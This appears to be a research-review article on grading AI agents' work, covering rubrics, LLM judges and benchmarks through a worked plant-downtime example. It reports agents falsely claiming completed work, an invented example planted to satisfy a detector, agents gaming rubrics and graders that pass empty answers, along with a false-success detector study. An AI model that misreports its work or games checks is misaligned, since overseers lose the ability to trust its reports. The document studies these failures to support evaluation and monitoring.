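| Fact in the reports | Relevance | Salience | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-204 caused the most downtime | 5 | 5 | 1.000 |
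| V-204 caused 31 hours | 5 | 4 | 0.875 |
| The total was 52 hours | 4 | 3 | 0.625 |
| One spare part arrived late | 2 | 1 | 0.125 |

A covers the first three facts, so its weighted recall is 2.5/2.625, or 0.95. Without weights it would be 0.75, because A leaves out a late delivery that nobody asked about. The next table combines the measures. It leaves out B's recommendation and D's assurance that the agent reviewed every report, because the reports can't confirm or refute either.

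| Deliverable | Precision | Precision with Core | Weighted recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 3/3 | 3/3 | 0.95 |
| B (filler) | 1/1 | No claims left | 0 |
| C (invented) | 0/3 | 0/3 | 0 |
| D (overclaim) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.38 |

The filler and the correct answer score the same on plain precision. Recall separates them, but it can't replace precision, because an agent can raise recall by writing more. On one set of prompts, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrote the longest answers of six models and had the highest recall (44.4%) and the lowest precision (28.6%).

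The list of needed facts must come from the sources. Jafari and colleagues criticise an earlier method that used the median number of claims in several models' answers as the target. If most of those models wrote filler, the target would be low enough for filler to meet.

In their own results, precision on biographies was only 6% to 14%, far below the 42% to 71% that Min and colleagues measured for older models. Most of the failed claims were unsupported rather than contradicted by the evidence, so the retrieved pages probably left out much that was true. The plant is less likely to have this problem because its eight reports are all the evidence there is.

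### Rubrics for one task against generic criteria

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading the deliverable from one specific task. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) contrasts a criterion that requires the acetaminophen dose for a user who weighs 50 kg with one that requires all relevant clinical facts. Only a grader who already knows the relevant facts can apply the second criterion.

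The plant's list of needs becomes a rubric with three yes-or-no items.

| Deliverable | Names the right part | Gives 31 of 52 hours | Figures cover all eight reports | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| B (filler) | No | No | No | 0 |
| C (invented) | No | No | No | 0 |
| D (overclaim) | Yes | No | No | 1 |

All four deliverables could pass a generic criterion such as "clear", and D might score highest on "thorough" because of its closing assurance, which could also mislead a grader on the third item. The grader should compare D's total of 20 hours with the 52 hours in the reports and ignore what the agent wrote about its own diligence.

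But the rubric is flawed because it would give 0, a lower score than D's, to an agent that admitted to opening only three reports and so named no part. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents on long professional projects, uses "fatal gates", which are faults that set the whole score to zero. With a gate for false statements about coverage, D would also score 0, so the plant would still need a separate label for work that is incomplete but honest.

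Studies that compare rubrics mostly favour specific ones:

- **Questions to a chatbot.** *RubricRAG* (2026) reports that rubrics written by people for a single question helped LLM judges tell good answers from bad ones better than coarser rubrics or no rubric.
- **Students' code.** In *Rubric Is All You Need* (2025), grading with rubrics for each question outperformed grading with general ones. Judging one criterion at a time also made the model strict, and it often gave zero unless the code met the criterion completely.
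- **Research reports.** *DEER* (2025) compared models' grades with 90 expert ratings of 45 reports. Agreement was already fairly high when the models gave one overall grade. It fell when the researchers added many detailed items and was highest once they also added guidance from experts on each task.

The *DEER* result suggests that knowledge of the task matters more than the number of rubric items. Splitting "thorough" into twenty smaller generic questions may produce worse grading than asking the single question. Task-specific rubrics can also miss things, as the checklists for the *Remote Labor Index* did.

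Some generic criteria are also easier to judge than others. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges with experts on research plans. The judges and experts agreed 78% to 84% of the time on whether a plan addressed the requirements, but only 50% to 66% of the time on whether its execution was clear. Choosing between two plans at random would give 50% agreement.

Grading each item yes or no is probably safer than allowing partial credit. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured agreement between people and LLM judges by macro F1, which averages the F1 score over the possible grades. Agreement was 0.72 to 0.76 with two grades and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of this difference is expected, because guessing among equally common grades gives 0.50 with two and 0.33 with three. LLM judges can still err with two grades, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a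 rubric's wording alone predicts verdicts better than chance.

The main drawback of specific rubrics is how much work they take to write. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes HealthBench, in which 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 medical conversations. *Xpertbench* (2026) uses 15 to 40 weighted checkpoints per task.

Having a model write the rubric is cheaper but risky. *RubricRAG* found that models tend to write generic criteria when they have no examples to follow. In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, scores from rubrics written by the model Qwen3.8-27B correlated moderately with experts' scores, but answers revised to pass those rubrics did no better on the experts' rubrics. An agent trained on such a rubric could learn to satisfy it without producing better work. For the plant, an engineer can write three good items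 in a few minutes and reuse them every month.

### What *Science or Slop?* measures across a whole paper

A rubric may not cover how the parts of a long report fit together. *Science or Slop?* looks for six kinds of break in that structure. Of its 390 AI-generated papers, 143 come from FARS, a system that runs experiments and writes them up, and 247 were submitted to Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers written mainly by AI. The researchers paired each with a human paper of the same type on the same problem, though the match is looser for 62 of the conference papers.

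Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the AI paper gets the worse score, with ties counting as half.

| Measure | What it counts | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-section references | Sections, figures, tables and similar items that no other section mentions | 0.905 |
| Figure exposition | Material in a method diagram that doesn't show the method | 0.809 |
| Citation isolation | Sentences that cite one work without relating it to another | 0.793 |
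| Evidence gap | Papers with result tables but no concrete example anywhere | 0.764 |
| Macro redundancy | Sentences at least half copied from an earlier section | 0.723 |
| Argument graph | Key claims that come before the sentence that best supports them | 0.586 |
| All six combined | Average of the three groups of measures | 0.859 |

Binoculars, a detector of AI writing, reached 0.687, and the better of two automated reviewers reached 0.685. The combined score performs worse than the best single measure because it gives the weaker measures a large share of the average. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human papers, the combined score detects 27% of AI papers, compared with 65% for cross-section references alone.

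An accuracy of 0.905 is evidence of AI authorship, but the comparison exaggerates how much it reveals about substance. Leading venues had accepted all the human papers, while Agents4Science had rejected 199 of its 247 submissions, so the pairs differ in selection as well as authorship. File formats may also contribute, because the researchers read the human papers from their source files but had to reconstruct 229 of the AI papers from PDFs, which could lose some cross-references. In 18 papers available in both formats, the reconstruction recovered nearly all the headings, but headings are easier to recover than references.

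Better evidence about quality comes from 1,177 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025. The combined score separated rejected from accepted papers better than chance in every year, including the years before ChatGPT, when AI authorship can't explain the difference. The estimated probability of AI authorship fell from 26% for papers reviewers rated 2 to 12% for those rated 9. In a separate set of 2026 submissions, papers with worse scores also got lower ratings for soundness and contribution. The measures appear to detect something reviewers dislike. But careful researchers may both do better science and write better cross-references, so a paper could lack cross-references and still have a sound result.

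The researchers also had an editing model try to improve the scores, giving it the definitions and the location of each fault. The model scattered references through one conclusion, mostly without connecting them to a claim. In a paper that had no concrete example, it invented one about a falling rubber ball, which replaced the missing content with the same fault as C's. The paper's evidence-gap score went from the worst value to the best.

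In a second procedure, another model compared every edit with the experiment records and undid unsupported ones. Where the records held no example, the revised paper stated this. After three rounds, the remaining distance from the human averages was 63% smaller than with the best alternative. Anyone who gives an agent feedback from a detector should add a similar check, because the agent learns from the feedback which content to fake.

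### Whether later work can use the deliverable

*DeliverBench* tests deliverables by making agents build on them. Its 11 projects, from financial due diligence to drug safety reporting, contain 150 subtasks. New material and client feedback arrive along the way, and the agent has to continue from its own earlier files, including any errors in them.

The best of seven systems, Claude Opus 5, scored 65.0 out of 100 on the finished projects. Every system scored 11.3 to 18.5 points lower on the final package than on its subtasks. Some of this drop may come from stricter grading, because the final rubric adds criteria for consistency between files and for acceptance of the whole package. In one failure, an agent recorded a corrected payment in its change note but left the old amount in the table that fed the calculation, so a grader who read only the note would have thought the correction was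 complete.

Across the systems, completeness averaged 75.8 and usability 54.4, so agents covered the requested topics more reliably than they produced work a client could use. An LLM judge gave these scores. It agreed with experts on 446 of 478 decisions (93%), but Liu and colleagues tested this on only one system and three projects and didn't correct for chance agreement.

Reusing earlier work in a later subtask can also expose missing work. In one project, Claude Opus 5 scored zero on the second subtask because it never submitted a required workbook. When the third subtask required that workbook, the model found it missing, rebuilt it with 3,327 rows of transactions, and went on to score 84.1, the highest result for that project.

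The plant can use this test without knowing the right answer. It gives a second agent the deliverable and the parts inventory, and asks it to prepare an order for a replacement. With A, the second agent orders V-204, and with B, it has nothing to order. With C, it finds no P-117 in the inventory, unless the invented number matches a real pump. D also passes, because the order for V-204 is the same whether the first agent read three reports or eight. The second agent must not have access to the incident reports, or it might do the missing work itself.

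### How much of the product a benchmark grades

Even a detailed test can fail to check the important part of a task. In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) compare what a task requires with what its grader examines. They audited 25 public tasks from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark in which agents connect business systems. For each task, they asked whether the tests compare the deliverable's contents with the source data.

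| Contents checked against the source | Tasks |
|---|---|
| All | 12 |
| Some | 10 |
| None | 3 |

In 13 of the 25 tasks, a deliverable could contain wrong data and still pass every test. Two people classified the tasks independently and agreed on 21 of them (kappa = 0.73). They judged most cases from the test code and confirmed two by running altered scripts.

One task required the agent to archive customer support tickets. A script passed all 14 tests even though it never contacted the ticket system, uploaded a table with only a header row and reported zero archived tickets. For another task, which required uploading a list of users, Hua and colleagues wrote three incorrect scripts. One uploaded five dummy users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled the email addresses. Each passed all six tests. Adding one comparison with the original file made all three fail, while the correct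 solution still passed. Eleven of the 13 vulnerable tasks produced collections of records, for which it is much easier to check that a file exists and has the right columns than to check every row.

Hua and colleagues call an unchecked property an evaluation gap only if the task's materials or the benchmark's own claims require that property. If the requirement comes from the wider workflow, as with a manager's signature, leaving it unchecked limits what the score can show but doesn't make the test wrong.

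The plant's brief requires the agent to read eight reports, so a rubric that doesn't check coverage would have an evaluation gap. A test that checks only for a part number and two figures would have the same gap, and C would pass it. The plant could close much of this gap by requiring a table with one row per incident, giving the report, the part and the hours. A program can then check that all eight reports appear and that the rows add up to the totals. An engineer can compare a few rows with the reports, including a report with a planted defect if the plant wants to test how closely the agent reads.

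## Using a language model as judge

A program can count the rows in a table of incidents, but it can't determine whether an explanation answers the question or whether two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. Developers often leave these decisions to an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares outputs. An LLM judge can read almost any document for much less than an expert would charge, but it can also give filler a good mark. That risk depends partly on what the developer asks it.

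### Three ways to ask for a verdict

The simplest method is to ask the judge for a single grade. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt for a rating from 1 to 10 based on qualities such as relevance, accuracy, depth and level of detail. Deliverable B, the filler about proactive maintenance, is relevant and contains nothing false. Deliverable C has plenty of detail, and if the prompt leaves out the incident reports, the judge can't tell that they don't mention pump P-117.

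In a pairwise choice, the judge reads two deliverables and picks the better one or declares a tie. This is useful for choosing between drafts, but it doesn't show when both are filler.

The judge can also go through a rubric and answer yes or no to each item. Deng, Farber and Tang (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, confirm with short student answers that judges match experts less well on finer scales. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research reports, combines the yes-or-no answers into a weighted score:

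score = (total weight of the items passed) / (total weight of all items)

Rubric items that forbid something are a problem because an agent can pass them by writing nothing. For example, the judge prompt in *CoCA* (2026) states that the answer "Apples are red" satisfies the item "Does not mention strawberries". The table shows an invented rubric with two such items applied to the plant's deliverables.

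| Item | Weight | A (correct) | B (filler) | C (invented) | D (overclaim) | Empty file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names V-204 as the worst part | 3 | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Gives 31 of 52 hours | 2 | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Names no part that is missing from the reports | 3 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives no wrong figure | 2 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Score | 10 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 60% | 50% |

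The empty file and the filler (B) both get half marks. If the last two items count only when the deliverable names a part, both drop to zero and the other scores stay the same. Incorrect answers can also pass when criteria are underspecified, as *RubricArmor* (2026) illustrates.

### How vague answers win

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured how far models' preferences differ from people's on five features of a response: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones). The paper tested both LLM judges and reward models. Reward models give each response a numerical score and often stand in for human raters during training.

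Their example compares two answers to a question about the health benefits of regular exercise. The specific answer is that exercise reduces the fat around the organs, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, followed by an explanation of the mechanism. The vague answer lists benefits for weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them. It covers more topics, and it would be hard to prove wrong.

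Vague and specific answers from ordinary use also differ in other ways, such as length, so the researchers made their own pairs:

1. GPT-4o answers a question.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the answer as a broad overview that touches on many aspects without detail.
3. GPT-4o rewrites that version to be specific again, going deeper into the most relevant aspect at roughly the same length.
4. The model under test compares the two rewrites. The original answer plays no part, so any quirks that rewriting introduces should affect both sides.

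Three people also compared the two versions in each pair, and the majority decided. Let mᵢ be 1 if the model prefers the vague version of pair i and 0 if it doesn't, and let hᵢ be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ mᵢ

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |mᵢ − hᵢ|

Skew is how often the model chooses the vague version, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with people. Both measures are necessary because a model and a group of people could each choose the vague version half of the time but disagree on every pair. Their skew would then be identical, but miscalibration would be 100%.

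On average, the four reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the vagueness pairs, which is worse than the roughly 50% expected from chance. They chose the vague version about 61% of the time. Three LLM judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, also differed from people most on vagueness and length. The reward models disagreed with people least on list formatting, about 15% of the time, because people liked lists too.

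The vagueness result warrants some caution for two reasons. Because the questions were about language-technology research, three of the researchers supplied the human labels, and they would probably have recognised the vague versions. They were also unanimous on only about 57% of the pairs. The reported agreement is higher, at 85.7%, because the formula counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement.

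The other reason is formatting. In the researchers' printed example of a reward model choosing wrongly, the vague answer has eight headings and the specific one is in paragraphs. In the separate test of list formatting, reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may be a preference for headings. An agent's filler often has headings too, so this weakens the explanation that reward models prefer vagueness more than it weakens the warning that a model judge may favor filler.

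### Retraining on vague copies

Part of the problem seems to come from the human choices used to train reward models. In a sample of 2,500 training examples, when only one of two responses was a list, people chose the list 65.5% of the time. Across the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, so the models relied on features people slightly disliked.

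Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct this with more training. They took pairs in which neither response was vague, had GPT-4o make the losing response vague, and kept the original winner as the right choice. They did the same for the other features. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, though results differed greatly between features. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

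| Feature | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| List formatting | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only vagueness and jargon clearly improved, but vagueness is the feature closest to filler. Overcorrection is a risk, and the researchers blame it for the slight rises in the last two rows. A judge whose examples all show general answers losing might also reject "No single part stands out" when it is true.

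The plant probably can't retrain a commercial judge, but it can still run the test. An engineer takes twenty sound reports, has a model write a vague version and then a specific version of each, and counts how often the judge chooses the vague one.

### Graders that pass an agent for doing nothing

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) got top-ranked scores on three automatic benchmarks by answering every question with the same irrelevant reply, which they had designed to cheat. Constant replies containing only self-praise won less than 1% of comparisons on one of the benchmarks, so ordinary filler would probably have scored far below the top.

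Later work has only partly closed the gap. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that widely used judges still accepted some nearly empty replies as correct, although a retrained judge almost never did. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that an auditing tool could get near-perfect scores on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

An agent that does no work can also pass a test when nobody is trying to cheat. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them if the database stays unchanged. An agent that does nothing therefore scores 38%, higher than a GPT-4o agent's 35%. Similarly, the LLM judge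 in WebArena, a test of agents that use websites, accepted an empty reply to questions that had no answer.

A test can easily give credit for missing work when taking no action is sometimes correct. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026), a test of AI scientists, includes a case with nothing to discover and awards 15 points for nominating nothing. Six of the eight attempts that earned those points had not handed in a submission. *Navital Gym* (2026), which tests agents on Indian business workflows, addresses this well by requiring an agent that declines a customer's request to give the correct reason code, which it can't reliably do without reading the order.

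Evaluators should test every grader on an empty answer and a generic answer before using it on real work. *Back to Basics* (2026), a test of web agents, similarly checked its graders on recordings of people doing the tasks correctly, copies cut off just before the last required step, and empty recordings. The LLM judge rejected every empty recording and passed 97.8% of the complete ones.

Empty answers are the easiest to catch, so catching them doesn't prove much. *Navital Gym* sets a ceiling of 25% for agents that read nothing, and three such agents solved 0, 0 and 2 of 50 payment tasks. But on its public tax tasks, a scripted agent that read everything and then made two careless mistakes still scored 80%.

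For the plant, a useful set of trial submissions would be:

- an empty file
- B
- a sound report on another plant's incidents
- a list of every part in the plant, which contains "V-204" and would pass a simple search for it
- A with one figure changed
- A itself, in case the grader rejects everything

B's score is the baseline for interpreting the others. If B gets 40 out of 100, a deliverable that gets 45 has received almost no points for its content.

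### Judges that agree with experts

LLM judges can do much better than this when they grade professional work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built an automated grader for legal documents, engineering designs and other deliverables from 44 occupations. *MKA* (2026) used a judge to check professional deliverables one criterion at a time. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) used both people and a judge to score answers to business-school cases.

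| Source | What counted as agreement | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Same preference between two deliverables, with partial credit for ties | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| *MKA* | Same pass or fail on a criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% |
| *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* | Scores within 10 percentage points | 40% | 46.7% |

In all three rows, the judge agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other. But the rows can't be compared with one another, because guessing would produce a different rate of agreement in each.

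Patwardhan and colleagues record a preference for the AI's deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a preference for the human expert's as 0. They measure agreement as the average of 1 − |H − A|, where H is the person's verdict and A is the grader's. A grader that called every comparison a tie would therefore score at least 50%. The experts scored 20.8 points above 50% and the grader 15.7, or about three quarters as much.

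That is still a good result for a grader that takes minutes, since an expert takes over an hour for one comparison. But the grader was based on GPT-5, and it agreed less with experts on work by capable OpenAI models. Models often favour their own writing, so the plant should use a judge from a different company than the agent. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't grade them reliably, and they don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

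The *MKA* figure is higher because its criteria are much narrower. All three human raters gave the same verdict on 99.7% of them. When the judge wrongly failed a deliverable, it had usually required exact wording or structure, or read the code of an interactive product without running it. Errors also accumulate as rubrics get longer. If errors are independent, a judge that is right on 96.2% of criteria gets every item right 89% of the time on a three-item rubric, but only 46% of the time on a twenty-item one.

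The business-case judge was more lenient than people by 6.4 percentage points on average, so it would let too much through if it used a pass mark meant for human graders.

A judge also does better with something to compare the work against. *MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun et al., 2026), a test of agents that work across services such as email and calendars, gave its judge a reference solution and took the majority of three verdicts. The result matched human review in 92% to 100% of audited cases. In *BIABench* (Pan, Panzeri et al., 2026), a test of microscope-image analysis, a judge rated methods, quality checks and documentation against an expert's rubric, and those ratings couldn't separate correct analyses from wrong ones. This is close to the plant's situation, since C could come with an excellent description of its method.

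Good agreement on deliverables is consistent with the judges' failure to find what professional editors called slop. The editors hardly agreed with each other about what was slop, whereas a deliverable can be checked against a criterion such as "gives 31 of 52 hours", which leaves little room for opinion.

### Whose opinion the judge matches

A judge's published agreement with humans also depends on which people supplied the labels. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 summaries of news articles that three experts and five crowdworkers had all rated on four qualities, including coherence and relevance. Scores from one judge, the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers' ratings.

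Each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so they probably weren't just careless. But they didn't agree on which summarising program had done better. The program that wrote a summary explained about 1% of the variation in their ratings, which is no more than chance, compared with 18% to 34% in the experts' ratings. The crowdworkers' ratings varied more with the article, so they may partly have been rating the news story.

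When Narayanan increased the judge's size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, its average correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, but its correlation with the crowdworkers never exceeded 0.06 at any size tested. The experts' ratings predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the judge's did.

The result comes from one dataset, and the two groups worked differently. The experts rated in two rounds and saw each other's scores before the second, which would have brought their ratings closer together. The result still gives the plant a reason not to rely on a judge's published agreement with other raters. It also shows that labels can be consistent and still measure the wrong thing. Before the plant compares a judge with its own engineers' labels, it can check that those labels distinguish sound reports from copies with the details deliberately removed.

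### A procedure for judging deliverables

The judge needs the brief, the eight incident reports and a rubric of yes-or-no items. It should then take these steps for each item:

1. **Quote the passage.** The judge copies the sentence that meets the item before giving its verdict, and fails the item if there is none. The judge prompt in *OpenRubrics* (2025) similarly requires concrete evidence from the response first. For factual items, the judge should also quote the incident reports that support the sentence. A program can search for both quotations, which catches any that the judge invented.
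2. **Name the missing item.** If the answer is no, the judge states exactly what is absent, such as "no part named" or "hours from five reports". "Needs more depth" doesn't count, because an agent can respond to it with more filler and an engineer can't check it.

Applied to the question of which part was worst, these two steps would give:

| Deliverable | Quotation from the deliverable | Support in the reports | Missing |
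|---|---|---|---|
| A | V-204, 31 of 52 hours | All reports that list downtime for V-204, and the total | Nothing |
| B | None | None | The name of a part |
| C | P-117, 38 of 61 hours | None | Any mention of P-117 |
| D | V-204, 14 of 20 hours | Three reports | Hours from the other five |

The judge can find the gap in D's figures this way, but it still can't check D's closing assurance without the trace. LLM judges also have a poor record of detecting false success, where the agent claims to have completed the task but the final state of the system contradicts that claim.

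The last step tests the judge. The developer adds several paragraphs like B to a sound deliverable, without adding any facts, and asks the judge to choose between the original and the padded copy. If the judge picks the padded copy, it shouldn't be used to choose between drafts, and the grades it gives to individual drafts are suspect too.

The developer should run this comparison in both orders and count a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara et al., 2026) tested judges on 60 pairs of answers that met the same number of requirements. Llama-3.1-8B chose an answer by its position in 58 of those pairs.

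Comparing a deliverable with an identical copy is another simple check, since the judge should always declare a tie. But a judge that declares ties too often can also pass. In the same study, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 trials, whether its instructions were neutral or strict. When one answer was better, it picked that answer 82.4% of the time with the neutral instructions and 58.8% with the strict ones. The padded-copy test should therefore be paired with one in which the judge compares A with a version without its part number and hours, and has to choose A.

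## Predicting false completion claims from wording and action patterns

A false completion claim can be highly specific. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) gives the example of an airline's agent that tells a customer it has refunded $686 to their card, when the airline's database has no record of the refund. The exact sum would raise the claim's specificity score. At the plant, Deliverable D, the overclaim, ends with "all eight reports reviewed". The agent behind Deliverable A, the correct answer, could truthfully have written the same words, so a checker can't tell from them alone which agent did the work.

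Comparing an agent's claim with its files and logs would show whether the claim is true, but the checker must know what to look up for each kind of claim. It takes less work to learn from past runs which phrases and actions tend to accompany false claims, then have people check the new runs that resemble them. Advani tested this method in June 2026.

### How Advani labelled the runs

The study covers two public tests of AI agents. In τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, agents handle customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecom company, while a language model plays the customer. A program checks whether each run succeeded, mainly by comparing the final database with the correct one. Of 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed.

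Advani sorted the failures by searching each agent's last message for set phrases. A run counted as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "all set" and no phrase such as "I cannot" or "unable to process". It counted as an honest failure if the message contained only phrases of the second kind, and as ambiguous if it contained both kinds or neither. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 ambiguous cases.

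In AppWorld, coding agents carry out personal tasks such as shopping and payments by calling simulated apps. When an agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database, and separate tests check what the agent changed, so the labels don't depend on wording. Advani excluded two agent designs that recorded "success" every time they finished, along with runs that stopped without recording anything. That left 1,879 failed runs, of which 1,425 were false successes and 454 were honest failures.

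### How common false success was

False success made up 45% of failures in the airline domain, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. The share also varied by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model reasons at length before it acts, but it tended to conclude that an action must have worked instead of checking. Across all 9,876 runs, including the successful ones, about 6% were false successes.

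Telecom may be so different because the simulated customer can check the result independently. Advani treats this as a hypothesis, since it rests on one domain with 15 false successes. In AppWorld the share was 75.8%, but that figure depends on which agent designs Advani excluded. The models were also older, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### How the detector works

1. **Turn the run into text.** For customer service, this is the agent's last message. For AppWorld, it is the sequence of calls, such as "GET_amazon_cart". GET calls read information and POST calls usually change something.
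2. **Count single items and neighbouring pairs**, such as "successfully" and "refund of". The program ignores any that appear in only one run.
3. **Weight the counts by inverse document frequency**, so that rare phrases count for more than common ones.
4. **Combine the weighted counts into a probability.** Logistic regression uses p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + Σ wᵢxᵢ)), where xᵢ is the weighted count of item i, wᵢ is the importance that training gave it, and b is a constant. If b is −2 and two phrases contribute 1.5 and 1.1, the sum is 0.6 and p is 65%.
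5. **Sort the runs by probability** and send the highest to a person.

Advani also tried XGBoost and DeBERTa. XGBoost replaces the formula in step 4 with 300 small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. DeBERTa is a neural network with 184 million parameters.

A company monitoring its agents needs to tell false successes from genuine ones. The detector learned to do this for customer service, but every AppWorld run in the study had failed, so there it learned to separate false successes from failures the agent had reported. That is much less useful, because the agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already shows which kind of failure it was.

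### Results on four kinds of split

Advani divided the runs into training and test sets in four ways. The table gives AUROC.

| Test runs | Customer service, logistic regression | Customer service, XGBoost | AppWorld, XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 0.913 | 0.940 | 0.972 |
| From a model family not used in training | 0.904 | 0.913 | 0.856 |
| From tasks not used in training | 0.849 | 0.825 | 0.953 |
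| From the other domain (airline or retail) | 0.696 | 0.665 | Not applicable |

DeBERTa scored 0.827 on unseen customer-service tasks, so the larger model brought no benefit.

The random split inflates scores because a detector can learn which tasks agents usually fail and then be tested on the same tasks. The airline domain, for example, has only 50 tasks (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026, *GAUGE*), so its 1,797 runs average about 36 per task. Advani considers the split by task the cleanest of the four, and the study's main results are the scores from that split, about 0.83 for customer service and 0.95 for AppWorld.

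Even the AUROC of 0.83 may come largely from separating telecom runs from the others. Telecom has 15 of the 616 false successes but 3,608 of the 8,146 genuine ones. A program that flagged every airline and retail run and no telecom run would have an AUROC of 0.71 using only the domain. If XGBoost ranked all telecom runs below all the others, its overall 0.825 would correspond to only about 0.71 within airline and retail. The detector scored 0.834 on a smaller test set balanced across domains, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the paper doesn't state whether the detector had trained on those runs or their tasks.

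### Choosing what share of runs to flag

If a company can check only one run in ten, it can flag the 10% with the highest scores. Advani compared XGBoost with the best LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, at three flag rates.

| Runs flagged | False successes the detector found | Detector's flags that were right | False successes the judge found | Judge's flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
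| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

At a 10% flag rate, the detector finds 72% of false successes and the judge finds 13%, but these figures aren't directly comparable because the two had different test sets. The share of all runs that are false successes equals the flag rate times precision, divided by recall. This is 0.10 × 0.50 / 0.72, or 7%, in the detector's test set and 0.10 × 0.58 / 0.13, or 45%, in the judge's. When 45% of runs are false successes, even a perfect judge that flags 10% of runs can find only 22% of the false successes.

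The detector's 72% recall also fits the random split better than the split by task. If scores follow bell curves, 7% of runs are false successes, and the company flags 10% of runs, the random split's AUROC of 0.94 gives a recall of about 72%. The task split's AUROC of 0.83 gives about 45%, with about a third of the flags correct. A judge with Sonnet's best AUROC, 0.64, would find about 20% of false successes in the same runs. The detector's advantage on new tasks is therefore probably closer to twofold than fivefold. The detector is still worth using because it takes about a millisecond per run, while the judge takes about four seconds.

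### Why the judges did badly

Five judges, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, read customer-service runs under several prompts. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 at separating false successes from genuine ones. Giving the judges the benchmark's description of the correct actions didn't help.

Advani's explanation is that judges trust confident closing messages. Three judges gave failure scores from 0 to 1, and their scores were 0.27 to 0.36 lower for runs with confident closings than for runs whose closings admitted failure. It is reasonable to believe an agent that admits failure, but false and genuine successes both end confidently, so a judge that relies on the closing can't tell them apart. Removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC from 0.576 to 0.640, but with about 200 runs, that difference could be chance.

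On AppWorld, where judges saw only the calls, the best AUROC was 0.54, but this is poor evidence that the judges failed. They had to say whether the agent had completed the task in each of 200 runs, and it had failed in all of them. A perfect judge would answer "no" with equal confidence each time and score 0.5. Sonnet's scores of 0.27 to 0.37 are more informative because they show that it tended to rate false successes as more complete than honest failures. Advani thinks the judges took long, complex sequences of calls as a sign of finished work, but the study did not isolate the effect of length.

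### What read-only runs reveal

The best predictors of false success in AppWorld were calls that only read information, such as fetching a list of payments several times or looking up saved cards. Honest failures more often contained repeated attempts to place an order, or further calls after the agent had reported that it was done. Many agents that falsely claimed success had apparently looked up information without changing anything. An agent whose orders keep failing has a clearer sign that something is wrong.

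This pattern also reflects the kind of task. False success made up 94.5% of failures on Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading, but 65.2% on Amazon tasks, which require orders and payments. The detector may partly be detecting which app the task uses. A run that only reads is normal when the user asked a question. If the user asked for a refund and the trace contains no call that could issue one, a claim that the refund was issued is certainly false. A program can check for this without training, given which tasks require a change.

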